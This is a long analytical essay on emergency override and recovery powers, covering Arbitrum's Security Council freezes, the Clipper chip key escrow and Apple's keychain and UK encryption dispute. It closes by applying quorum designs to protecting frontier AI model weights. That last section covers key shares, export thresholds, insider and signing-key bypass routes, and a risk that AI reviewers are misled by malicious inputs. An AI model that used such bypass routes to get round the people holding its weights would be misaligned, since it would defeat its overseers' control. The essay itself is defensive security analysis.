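Nine council members can remove another member. If four refuse to act, the remaining eight are too few to remove them, but token holders can do so by vote. Removal requires five-sixths of the votes cast, and the tokens voting for removal or abstaining must make up at least 10% of all eligible tokens. The council therefore cannot stop token holders from removing a holdout, but a vote will take too long to help in the emergency at hand.

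Assembling nine members quickly is hard. If each member is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that four or more are missing is only 0.2%. But if the council must act within a few hours and each member has a 20% chance of being asleep or out of reach, the chance of failure is about one in five. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* asks for members in different time zones who can be contacted in an emergency and take part in drills.

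The council has sometimes acted very quickly. In October 2025 it completed an emergency upgrade about two hours after hearing of a software fault, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026 it took 66 hours to deal with a flaw that would have let anyone remove the DAO's ability to carry out constitutional changes. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 24 May, explains that an attack would have spent seven days in a queue, during which the council could cancel it, and that the council could also have restored the DAO's access afterwards. The delay and the emergency power worked well together in this case, but if an attack had succeeded, the DAO would have depended on the council to restore its constitutional powers, including the power to abolish the council.

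### Moving ether without its owner's key

On 18 April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether. About a quarter of the money was on Arbitrum One, where the Security Council froze 30,765.67 ether two to three days after the theft. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dated 21 April, puts the freeze at 11:26 p.m. Eastern time that day. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before then. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives the date as 20 April, which must be right.

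The council moved the ether to a holding address without having the thief's key. It temporarily changed a contract on Ethereum so that it could send Arbitrum a transfer that appeared to come from the thief's address, then restored the original contract. This all happened in one indivisible step and affected no other user. Law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity.

Most replies on Arbitrum's forum were grateful, but several members were uneasy about the precedent. One pointed out that the council had moved ether without its holder's consent, and asked when it could do so again and how soon a vote had to follow. Another, Robby Greenfield, supported the freeze but observed that nothing in the mechanism limited its use to recovering stolen money. A third wrote that "Governance shouldn't rely on luck" and complained that there were no published criteria for using the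 power.

They had a point, because the constitution's example of an emergency is a critical vulnerability that could compromise one of the DAO's own chains, and the KelpDAO theft began elsewhere. The words "such as" before the example allow for other cases, but the council decides which ones qualify. Greenfield also praised the council for acting within hours, but it had taken days. The freeze succeeded partly because the thief had left the ether where it was.

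The council's independence has limits too. Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing. If members ever sign without checking, whoever prepares the transactions effectively controls their nine votes.

### Getting the money out again

The holding address was meant to be safe because only a DAO vote was supposed to release the ether. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that a preliminary vote in early May passed with 90.96% in favour of giving the ether to a joint effort to cover the victims' losses.

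By then, according to Unchained, families with three unpaid court judgments against North Korea, worth more than $877 million, were also claiming the ether. They argued that North Korean hackers had stolen it and that it was therefore North Korean property. On 1 May a federal court in New York barred the DAO from moving it. The families' lawyer, Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served the order by posting it on the DAO's forum. Aave, a lending platform involved in the recovery effort, replied that "a thief does not own what he steals", according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026).

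A week later Judge Margaret Garnett allowed the DAO to vote and to transfer the ether to Aave's company, but the restriction would still apply after the transfer (yyctrader, in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*). The next hearing was set for 5 June (OneKey, *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave's Bid to Unlock $71M*, 2026). The families could hardly have served a court order on an anonymous thief, but once the council had taken the ether into the DAO's custody, the court could block access to it.

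The council used the same override again in October, after thieves stole about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) puts the start of the main theft at 20:05 UTC on 29 October. The council acted four hours later, at 00:08. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council froze 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together about half a percent of the total theft. ARB tokens also carry votes, and the thieves held almost half of the 150 million needed for a quorum on a constitutional change.

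On 5 November, Binance asked for the assets back. 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance expected the process to take about 49 days and offered the council's members unlimited compensation for any legal claims against them. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December votes in favour totalled 160.6 million ARB, with voting due to close two days later and a delay of at least 18 days to follow. A court in Abu Dhabi had meanwhile issued an injunction. While Binance waited, the value of the frozen ether fell from about $19 million at the start of November to about $13 million in early December.

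### What a delay can catch

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026, when an attacker took over its Security Council's administrative powers. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes the company's statement, and Garcia (2026) reports that experts suspected North Korea. According to Four Pillars, a research firm, any two of the council's five members could approve a change, with no waiting period before it took effect. If each member has the invented 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are is about 0.4%. A day's delay would have given the other three members a chance to notice and cancel the takeover.

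A delay would have helped only if someone had been watching. Sky Mavis didn't notice the Ronin theft until six days after it happened, so a one-day delay would not have prevented it, but the 18-day delay that Arbitrum imposes after a vote might have.

A freeze has to be immediate, because a thief who saw it coming could move the money. Arbitrum's practice of freezing money at once and releasing it slowly is sensible, because mistaken payments, unlike mistaken freezes, usually can't be reversed. But the kind of contract change that sends stolen ether to a holding address could also send anyone's ether to the council members. Only the constitution and the members' honesty prevent that. A mechanism that could send money only to the holding address would be just as fast, and nine corrupt members could then lock up the chain's money but not take it.

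### Powers that lapse

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives accounts readable names, has a council with a narrower emergency power. Four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal that ENS DAO has approved, but they cannot make payments or pass proposals themselves. ENS DAO created the council because few token holders vote, which might let an attacker win control of its large treasury.

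| Override | What it could do | Who held it | When it expired | Who could cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EIP-999, never used | Restore one deleted program | The people running Ethereum's computers | It was a single change | Nobody alone, but anyone could refuse to install it |
| Ronin's permission | Add the Axie DAO's signature | Sky Mavis | No expiry date | The Axie DAO, by withdrawing it |
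| Arbitrum's council | Change any of the chain's software at once | 9 of 12 elected members | No expiry date, but members' terms end | Nobody in time, though token holders can abolish the power later |
| ENS's council | Cancel approved proposals | 4 of 8 members | After two years, anyone can end it | Token holders, unless the council cancels their vote |

A time limit works when the situation it restores is safe. If Ronin's permission had expired, the bridge would have gone back to needing five real signatures, but if Arbitrum's freeze expired after a month, the ether would go back to the thief. Arbitrum's time limit therefore belongs on the power to freeze, which the DAO could renew each year, and not on the freeze itself.

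ENS chose its expiry rule to guard against a captured council. ENS DAO acknowledges that whoever controlled the council could expel the other members and cancel every proposal, including one to take away the council's power, which would lock token holders out of their own organisation. But after two years any member of the public can remove that power, and the council cannot cancel the removal.

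## Recovery keys as backdoors: the Clipper chip and Apple's keychain

Every use of Arbitrum's override appears on a public ledger, where the people affected can see it and complain. In 1993 the US government proposed a way to override the encryption on telephone calls without the callers noticing. Two agencies had to cooperate to use it, which made it an emergency path with its own quorum, but critics saw it as a backdoor, a way into a protected system for someone other than its owner. Apple, by contrast, later destroyed its own means of overriding the lock on its customers' stored passwords. Since 2025 a dispute with the British government has tested how much a company gains by giving up such a power.

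### A key in two halves

The Clipper chip was meant for encryption devices that attach to an ordinary telephone. The White House (1993) announced that the chip would scramble calls more strongly than many commercial products, while police could still listen in with legal authority. According to the cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, each call had its own key, and the chip transmitted a copy of it at the start of the call, encrypted with a second key that the government could obtain. Anyone who recorded the call therefore also recorded the encrypted copy of its key.

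The second key was 80 bits long and unique to each chip. According to official documents that Godwin (1994), a lawyer at a digital rights group, forwarded to a mailing list, the government would split each key into two components. The standards agency NIST would hold one and a division of the Treasury the other. Police would show both agencies their legal authorisation, normally a court order, and then combine the components.

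Each component was as long as the key, which had 80 binary digits. If a key starts with 1011, the government can pick 0110 at random for the first component and calculate 1101 for the second, so that the key has a 1 wherever the components differ and a 0 wherever they match. Either component alone is compatible with every possible key, like a single share in Shamir's scheme. Cutting the key in half would have been careless, because an agency with 40 of the digits would have had only about 1.1 trillion possibilities left to try.

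This was a 2-of-2 scheme. With the invented 2% chance that each keyholder is corrupt, both agencies would be corrupt 0.04% of the time, or 1 in 2,500. But both belonged to the executive branch, and a further 0.5% chance that a president could pressure them both would raise the total to 0.54%, more than 13 times as high. NIST told the Senate that a working group was considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative keyholders, which would have reduced this risk.

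The quorum protected each key only until its first use. Each key belonged to a chip rather than to a single call, so once police had combined the components, they could decrypt any recorded call from that chip, including calls the court order did not cover.

Clipper failed largely because nobody had to use it. The White House (1994) announced it as a voluntary federal standard, and private buyers gained nothing from a spare key that two agencies kept for the police. The New York Times (1994) reported that Blaze, then at AT&T, had found a flaw that would let two people use the chip without the police being able to listen in. NIST (1994) replied that the design met its objective of providing very secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps.

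Even without the flaw, criminals could have bought encryption that had no spare key. Clipper would have helped the police only against people who chose to use it, unless the government banned the alternatives. Industry executives feared that the government would eventually ban them, and that a federal standard was a first step towards requiring the chip in private products. The chip was defunct by 1996.

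### Why a spare key adds risk

The government turned to broader proposals, under which companies or other "trusted third parties" would store users' keys and release them to the police. Eleven cryptographers and security experts assessed these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They examined what any system would need in order to give governments covert access to encrypted data, and what burdens this would place on everyone else, rather than looking for a flaw in one design as Blaze had done with Clipper.

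They argue first that the extra path gives a thief a way around the ordinary key, as the officer's emergency key did in the 5-of-7 scheme. The people who run the recovery service can also abuse it or take bribes, and the user may not know who they are.

Storing many people's keys together is riskier than storing them separately. Suppose a million companies each keep a spare key in their own vault, and each vault has a 0.1% chance of being broken into each year. About 1,000 companies lose a key every year. If one agent keeps all million keys in a single vault with the same 0.1% risk, the average loss is still 1,000 keys a year, but it comes from losing all million keys at once in about one year in a thousand. The risk is also unlikely to stay at 0.1%, because a thief who would spend $100,000 to break into one company's vault might spend many millions to break into this one.

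Key recovery systems are also complex. A recovery agent has to recognise genuine requests from thousands of police forces, answer them quickly and reject forgeries that may look just as urgent. Nextgov's *Experts pan administration's key-recovery infrastructure* (1997) quotes Blaze, one of the eleven, as saying that such systems are "extraordinarily hard" to design, build and operate safely. He added that key recovery would make an almost free technology expensive.

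Recovery can also undo a precaution called forward secrecy. Many systems delete the key to a conversation when it ends, so that a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. A recovery system has to keep that key, or an encrypted copy of it, for as long as the police might want it.

In 2015, after American and British officials renewed their calls for access, all eleven experts and four others returned to the subject in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They argued that the danger had grown because far more of life now depended on computer networks. According to ESJ's *Experts Say Government Surveillance Backdoors Actually Make Things Worse* (2015), they expected access requirements to introduce flaws that would be hard to detect among millions of apps and connected services. They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that builds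 a means of access for the British or American government will find it harder to tell the Chinese government that none exists.

Such abuse had already happened in 2004 and 2005, when intruders took over the wiretapping functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges for lawful police requests and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The case shows that the risk is real but not how common such abuse is, because few people are in a position to report a successful intrusion.

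### Pressure to widen the use

A recovery path may also attract new uses. It is expensive to build but easy to reuse for another purpose, and once it exists the company can no longer object that it lacks the means. Clipper is modest evidence for this. The 1993 announcement concerned telephones, and ten months later the White House said it would work with industry on other key escrow products, particularly for computers.

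Apple met the same objection in 2021, when it announced software to check customers' own devices for images of child abuse. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material. Apple quietly shelved the plan the following year (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). It never put the software into use, so nobody can tell whether governments would have made such demands.

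Wider use is not always abuse, since a court might have good reason to extend a power from terrorism to kidnapping. But the owner accepted the recovery path for one purpose and may have no say in later ones.

### Recovery with and without the owner's knowledge

*The Risks of Key Recovery*, by Abelson and colleagues, points out that owners and governments need different things. Owners mostly want to recover stored files. For example, a company that encrypts its accounts needs to be able to read them after the only employee with the key dies. The paper does not argue against backups for such cases. But owners rarely need to recover the key to a telephone call, because they can call again.

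| | Recovery by the owner | Secret access for a third party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra way in for a thief | Yes | Yes |
| Possible corrupt insiders | People the owner has chosen | People the owner may never have heard of |
| What a thief gains | One owner's data | Potentially every user's data |
| Speed | A wait of days is often acceptable | Police may want access within hours |
| Warning to the owner | Possible at every use | Would defeat the purpose |
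| Coverage | Mainly stored data | Conversations as well |

Any recovery scheme therefore adds another way in, some risk from insiders and some complexity. An owner can limit these problems by requiring several keyholders, keeping the spare key offline and testing it at long, regular intervals.

The two columns differ most clearly in secrecy. The safest recovery paths in the earlier cases relied on telling people that recovery was under way. Arbitrum's delays give users time to withdraw their money, a keyholder in the Paralysis Proofs scheme can answer a challenge, and officers of the domain name system could watch staff use their cards. An owner who must not learn that anyone has used the path cannot object in time or notice a theft afterwards. Other people can still check, such as a judge beforehand and an auditor later, but the judge's check does not stop a thief who bypasses the official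 procedure.

### The case for lawful access

Defenders of lawful access reply that investigators sometimes need the data, and that good safeguards can keep the risk acceptably low. In November 2026 a British government spokesperson compared encrypted data with a home, a parcel or a car, all of which a judge can allow the police to search (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The spokesperson added that the government never has direct access to a company's systems.

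The comparison explains why the state might have a right to the data, but it has little bearing on the risk of theft. Stolen recovery keys could expose millions of people's data, whereas learning how the police open one front door doesn't let burglars into millions of homes. Still, Apple has held the keys to most ordinary iCloud data for years and has handed over data in response to warrants, and no theft of those keys has become public. This is some evidence that a careful company can manage the risk, but weaker evidence that the thousands of smaller companies covered by a general law could do so.

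Two senior technical specialists at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that if police cannot get data from the company, they may hack the suspect's device instead. This gives the government a reason to keep software flaws secret rather than have them repaired, which leaves everyone who uses that software exposed. That is a real drawback of refusing access. But hacking takes effort for each target, which limits how many people the police can investigate this way, whereas a company with a recovery key can open one account almost as easily as another.

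The two sides disagree mainly about scale. The defenders have a reasonable case if a vault holds a few thousand keys and a court reviews each request, but even a very small chance of failure may be too high if it holds everyone's keys.

### Ten guesses

Apple runs a vault of about that size for its customers' keychains, the collections of passwords stored on their phones and computers. Someone who loses every device needs a way to recover the passwords, but if Apple could simply send them, a thief inside the company could steal them.

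An iPhone encrypts the keychain with random keys and stores a locked copy of those keys, called an escrow record, with Apple. A group of hardware security modules guards the record. To recover the keychain, the customer signs in on a new device and enters the passcode of an old one. According to Apple's security guide, if a majority of the modules approve the request, they unlock the record and send it to the new device, which uses it to decrypt the keychain. With this quorum of machines, one faulty module cannot block recovery, and one that a thief has tampered with cannot approve it alone.

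Passcodes are short, so the protection depends on limiting guesses. A computer that tried 1,000 codes a second would get through all million six-digit codes in under 17 minutes. The modules allow only ten attempts, so a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance is much higher if the customer chose a common code such as 123456. After several failures, the customer has to call Apple to get more attempts. After the tenth, the modules destroy the record and, in Apple's words, "the keychain is lost forever."

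The limit would offer little protection if an Apple employee could raise it. It is part of the modules' internal software, and changing that software required special access cards, which Apple destroyed. CircleID (2016) reports that Apple put them through a blender. According to a later version of Apple's guide, the modules delete their private key if anyone tries to alter the software or extract the key. Customers who still have a device can then use it to create a new record, so only those who have lost all their devices at that point lose their passwords.

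### What Apple gave up

Apple can no longer give a customer an eleventh guess, even if the customer is now sure of the passcode. It cannot change the modules' rules to comply with a court order to open a record, and a criminal cannot get the rules changed by blackmailing an employee. Apple also cannot repair the modules' software, so if someone discovers a serious flaw in it, the company has to replace the modules and move customers to new ones.

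A customer who loses every device and has forgotten the passcode loses the keychain. An heir who never knew the passcode gets ten guesses, the same as a thief. An attacker who can sign in to an account could destroy the record by using up the guesses, although having to call Apple partway through makes this harder.

CircleID doubts that Apple could have solved the problem by putting one copy of the cards in its chief executive's safe and another in the FBI director's. If each copy works alone, this is a 1-of-2 scheme, and a thief can choose the weaker safe. If both are necessary, it is a 2-of-2 scheme like Clipper, and either holder can refuse. Both versions would restore the power to rewrite the rules for every customer's record, and much of the vault's strength comes from nobody having that power.

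Outsiders have to take Apple's word that nobody kept a spare card. Even if nobody did, destroying the cards protects only the records in the existing modules. Apple still writes the software on its customers' phones, and a future update could send the random keys to a different vault with different rules.

Apple offers a similar choice for most other iCloud data, including backups, through an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection.

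| Protection | Can Apple read the data? | If the customer loses every device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard iCloud protection | Yes, for most categories | Apple can usually help restore the data |
| Advanced Data Protection | No | The customer needs a recovery key or a trusted contact |
| Keychain recovery | No | The customer needs the old passcode and has ten attempts |

Apple's *iCloud security overview* warns that people who set up a recovery key may permanently lose access to their accounts if they lose both the key and their trusted devices. Under standard protection, Apple can use the same keys to help locked-out customers and to comply with a warrant.

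### The British notice

In January 2025 the British government secretly gave Apple a technical capability notice, an order that requires a company to be able to supply data when it receives a warrant. The Washington Post revealed the notice the next month. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, court documents described a demand for access to iCloud data worldwide, including data under Advanced Data Protection. Apple was to remove the encryption where "reasonably practicable".

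Apple could not decrypt that data, because only its customers' devices held the keys. The government said Apple should change the system so that it could. Instead, in February 2025, Apple stopped letting British customers turn the feature on. New customers got standard protection, under which Apple holds the keys to most of their data and can respond to warrants. Their stored passwords are still end-to-end encrypted, so Apple cannot read them.

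*Two-Tier Encryption in the UK* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple as saying that it cannot disable the feature for customers who have already turned it on. They must do so themselves, within a period that Apple will announce, to keep their iCloud accounts. In September 2026, Tsai was still wondering whether Apple would lock out those who refused.

American officials objected to the worldwide demand, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued another order in September. The new order covered only British users, according to a later Financial Times report summarised in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. In October 2025 the tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first legal challenge, with the agreement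 of both Apple and the government, because circumstances had changed.

Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026. The government argued that even admitting the notice existed would harm national security. On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Crane (2026) summarises their reasons in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, from the chambers of some of the barristers in the case. The judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, and it had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. They concluded that anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice.

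The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. A related case brought by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty was due for a full hearing in January 2026, then in December, and the parties now expect one in the first half of 2027. By then the government will have had the access it wanted to new customers' data for more than two years.

### Refusing to build a path

Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. Its actions in Britain are consistent with that, but the government did not need a new backdoor after Apple withdrew the feature that lacked one. Martin concludes that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing it. For a new British customer, the practical result is much the same as if Apple had kept a recovery key for the police, except that the customer can also use the key to recover lost data.

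People outside Britain kept the feature, and existing British users kept their encryption for as long as they left it on. A company that cannot decrypt its users' data can therefore protect what it has already encrypted. One that operates in many countries can also limit an order's effects to the country that issued it, but new customers there are still unprotected.

The government's spokesperson defended the notice by saying that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." By this reasoning, a company that has been able to open its customers' data may need permission to stop. If the tribunal accepts that, a company that wants to give up its override will be safer doing so before anyone relies on it. The government could still try to order a company that never had an override to create one, but it could not describe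 this as maintaining an existing ability.

Publicity seems to have limited the demand more than cryptography did. The notice reportedly changed from a worldwide one to a British one after a leak and months of American pressure. That pressure would have been much less likely if the order had stayed secret, because Apple could not campaign openly against it. In a letter to the tribunal, two members of Congress complained that Britain had let Apple brief the vice-president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The tribunal has not yet decided how much of the notice Apple may disclose, so British customers who lost the feature because of the order still cannot read it.

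## Applying the lessons to frontier model weights

Apple could destroy the cards that controlled its keychain vault because customers who still had a device could create a new recovery record. If a frontier model's developer encrypts every copy of the weights and then loses the keys, it has nothing to make a new copy from. It therefore needs a recovery path, but published security plans focus mostly on preventing theft and contain little about how the developer would regain access.

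### What the plans cover

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most detailed. It adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls to protect models from the best-resourced government attackers. Its two-person rule for critical operations also covers the keys that guard a model. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, the most closely vetted of five classes of staff. A developer can enforce this with a divided key or approval software. If a company's only three custodians are on the same flight, the remaining staff cannot approve operations on the weights.

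In commentary that the draft reproduces, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public safety depends on an immediate response. The draft adds no procedure for that situation. It also has no control for backing up weights, replacing lost keys or getting emergency access, although it allows chips to erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. Thiergart and colleagues describe the draft as partial, and the government baselines it builds on may fill some of these gaps. But an ordinary rule about backups would not determine who may decrypt them.

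Recovery arrangements take time to set up. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind the Security Level 5 standard wants American AI companies to be able to meet it within three to six months of choosing to. A company that waited until then to set up recovery would have to recruit keyholders, distribute key shares and test backups in the same few months.

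The secure weight module proposed in *AI Security Priorities* would hold the weights in write-once memory and perform only the operations needed to answer requests. If someone tried to break in, it would erase its contents, including that copy of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* says that who generates, holds and rotates the keys "must be addressed early". In the nearest existing products, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default. The module must also allow software updates and key changes without weakening its security, but the proposal includes no procedure for lost keys. The complete device is probably several years from production.

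RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends six controls for the weights of deployed models, all concerning access, storage or encryption. A longer list in an appendix adds that developers should back up weights regularly and keep the copies in secure locations. The list presents backups partly as a defence against theft, which is odd because each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

RAND's 2024 report is more useful on how recovery goes wrong. It notes that systems requiring several approvals often have a procedure for urgent access that bypasses them, and that people tend to neglect the security of this procedure. Backups can be neglected too. Uber, for example, kept copies of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers accessed them. An attacker may also disrupt an important service, expecting staff to skip some defences in their hurry to restore it.

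### Quorums and company leaders

Forethought calls for security that holds against even the most senior insiders. It suggests requiring permission from several parties and having separate teams control different stages of development. It also recommends calculating a digital fingerprint of a finished model's weights (a short number that changes if anyone alters them) and storing it in several safe places. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but expects this to be harder if they reduce productivity only slightly and people understand the reasons for them.

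Companies' published measures are more modest. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a composite AI lab based on companies' public documents. Access to the lab's most sensitive assets requires more than one person, but its defences are designed to stop non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. A chief executive who can give orders to the security engineers is much harder to stop than an unsophisticated insider.

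Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving people access to weights only while they need it and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's promise of strong access controls and authentication. It scores that developer's containment measures at 25% and calls for more detail on what counts as unauthorised access.

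**None of these documents discloses a quorum that binds a developer's own leadership**, with keyholders whom the chief executive cannot dismiss or overrule. A company might have one and keep it secret to protect the keyholders, but then outsiders could not check that it works. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It describes a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

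### Seven operations

A quorum could govern many different operations, and the cost of a block varies enormously between them. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $5 million an hour and $885 million a week. Blocking all of a similar company's models would cost it less than that at first, because many customers pay in advance. The other entries in this table are rough judgements.

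| Operation | One-hour block | One-week block | Permanent block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving weights to new machines | Almost nothing while the old machines work | Late arrival of new capacity | Loss of the model when the old machines wear out |
| Restarting after an outage | Up to $5 million | Up to $885 million, and customers leave for rivals | The whole product, although the weights still exist |
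| Fine-tuning | Almost nothing | A late improvement and idle researchers | A model that keeps its faults and falls behind |
| Urgent repair | An extra hour for attackers | Probably a shutdown until the repair | Retirement of the model |
| Access for evaluators | A rescheduled test | A late release, or one without the test | No independent check on the developer's claims |
| Export | Almost nothing | A late contract or relocation | Lost business, but no loss of secrecy |
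| Deletion | Almost nothing | Another week of guarding an unwanted copy | The cost of guarding it indefinitely |

If keyholders wrongly approve a restart, someone can switch the model off again, but nobody can reverse a wrongly approved export or deletion of the last copy. A high threshold therefore suits export particularly well, since delay does little harm and a mistake is permanent. It suits restarting poorly, since delay does more harm and a mistake can be undone.

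Moving a large model amounts to exporting it unless the destination is equally secure. The SL5 draft keeps each group of machines with direct access to the weights in a single building and forbids network links between such groups, so the weights have to be carried on encrypted drives. Third-party evaluation can be much safer. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines it as an assessment by an organisation separate from the developer. Many evaluators only need to send requests to the model, and those who have to examine the weights can do so on the developer's premises.

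Surplus copies of the weights, such as files left over from training, are a risk and should be easy to delete. But deleting the last copy has the same effect as losing every key, so it should require as many approvals as exporting the weights.

### Leaked weights and lost keys

A model's owner cannot recall stolen weights, even those taken from a device it supplied. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), which concerns models that run on customers' own devices, points out that cutting off a device's future updates and keys does not affect weights that someone has already extracted.

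One possible remedy is to build a model that works properly only on a device with a secret key. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* describes one such scheme, HPNN, and a later attack on it. The attackers inferred information about the key from the locked model's structure and weights and the scores it returned when they queried it, without ever reading the key from the device. Such locks may hinder some thieves, but an owner should not rely on them to make a stolen copy harmless.

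If a developer loses every key, the weights stay secret but nobody can use them. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that keeps its research, code and training data under different keys from the weights can train a replacement, though it will not be identical. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the sales lost in the meantime could exceed the cost of training. If half its revenue depended on the lost model and the replacement took three months, it could lose almost $6 billion.

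That loss is huge, but it has an upper limit and shrinks as newer models replace the old one. The harm from a theft has no obvious limit, and a thief can use an old model for as long as it remains dangerous. A model's age is therefore a poor reason to lower its export threshold, and if the developer no longer needs the model, deleting it is safer.

### An illustrative design

The design below is an illustration of how these operations could have different rules, and its waiting times in particular are guesses. It assumes that sealed hardware like the secure weight module exists and can load new versions of a model.

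The model runs in sealed modules at two sites. Encrypted backups are kept in two other places. The key to the backups exists only as seven shares, and any five of them can restore the key inside a new module. No organisation, including the developer, may supply more than two of the seven keyholders.

| Action | Who can take it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run an approved version | Company staff | Only in registered modules |
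| Stop all use | Any 2 keyholders | Ends after 72 hours unless 4 keyholders extend it or lift it early; each keyholder may join one stop in 30 days |
| Restart after an outage | Any 3 keyholders | Only an approved version |
| Emergency restart | 2 company duty officers, if fewer than 3 keyholders answer within an hour | Only the last approved version, in registered modules; immediate public notice; ends after 7 days; no repeat within 30 days; cannot override a stop |
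| Export weights, approve a new version, delete the last copy or change these rules | Any 5 keyholders | No emergency exception |
| Replace a keyholder | Any 5 keyholders | 14 days' notice; if the keyholder objects, an independent adjudicator decides |

At the invented rates used earlier, a 5-of-7 scheme has a 1 in 15 million chance of theft but a fairly high chance of lockout. Here, lockout usually means the company has to wait for a new version while customers keep using the old one. The exception is a disaster that destroys both sites, because restoring a backup also takes five shares. An owner who worries about that case could keep the backup key under a 5-of-9 scheme.

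The emergency restart lets two duty officers bypass the keyholders, but only to use a model that the company was already allowed to run. The modules can enforce this by comparing the model's fingerprint with the one that five keyholders approved. The officers never get a readable copy of the weights.

### A death and a fire

Suppose one keyholder dies. The model keeps running, and five of the remaining six start the 14-day replacement and then create a new set of shares. Until they finish, they can't export the weights if two or more of the six are unavailable. If each has a 5% chance of being unavailable, this happens 3.3% of the time, which is tolerable because exports can usually wait. If somebody has falsely reported the death, the keyholder has those 14 days to object.

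Suppose a fire destroys one site at 3 a.m. and cuts the power to the other, so that its modules lock. Three keyholders must approve a restart. Even if each keyholder has a 20% chance of being asleep or out of reach, there is only about a 1 in 200 chance that fewer than three will answer, assuming their absences are independent. The emergency restart is therefore rarely needed under that assumption. It is mainly useful when a fault also disables the phones or software that keyholders use to give approval.

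The fire test works only if the second site already has the weights. If the company had to send them after a disaster, it would need five approvals, a suitable set of machines and someone to carry the drives. If both sites burned down, it would also need spare modules, which the manufacturer might take months to supply.

A faulty software update could make every module at both sites wrongly detect an intrusion and erase itself. The company should install updates at one site and wait before installing them at the other.

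### An urgent flaw

The emergency restart doesn't help if the last approved version is dangerous. Suppose researchers discover a way to make the model write working cyberattacks. The company needs five approvals to run a repaired version. If each keyholder again has a 20% chance of being out of reach, it will fail to get five approvals about 15% of the time. The SL5 draft would slow the repair further, because it forbids interactive coding on machines with access to the weights and requires engineers to test and sign all code first.

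The company has a faster option if it can put a filter around the model, like the classifier that helped end the June 2026 suspension. Staff could add a filter without the quorum, provided it can only block requests and not change the model's answers. Removing a filter would take five approvals. If the filter isn't good enough, two keyholders can stop the model while engineers work on it.

A flaw in the modules is worse. The SL5 draft has AI chips accept only software signed by the manufacturer. If that signature is sufficient, anyone who controls the manufacturer's signing key may be able to install software that releases the weights without the quorum's approval. The modules should therefore require approval from five keyholders as well as the manufacturer's signature. That leaves a 15% chance of delay when a fix is urgent, so the company may have to shut the modules down before fixing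 them.

Keyholders under time pressure may ask AI systems to review the repair for them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that systems trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes and be misled by the same malicious inputs. If seven keyholders all rely on one model's opinion, a single error in it could mislead all of them, which is a common-cause failure. The danger is greater if they are guarding that same model's weights.

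### Three refusals

Three keyholders can block an export permanently. The quorum is meant to allow this if the developer wants to sell the weights to a reckless buyer. The other four can still restart the model after an outage, so the company keeps its existing product and most of its income.

But the same three can also block every new version. A week's delay is a nuisance, but after a year the product may be obsolete. The other four cannot replace any of them, because a replacement takes five votes. Lowering that number would make theft easier.

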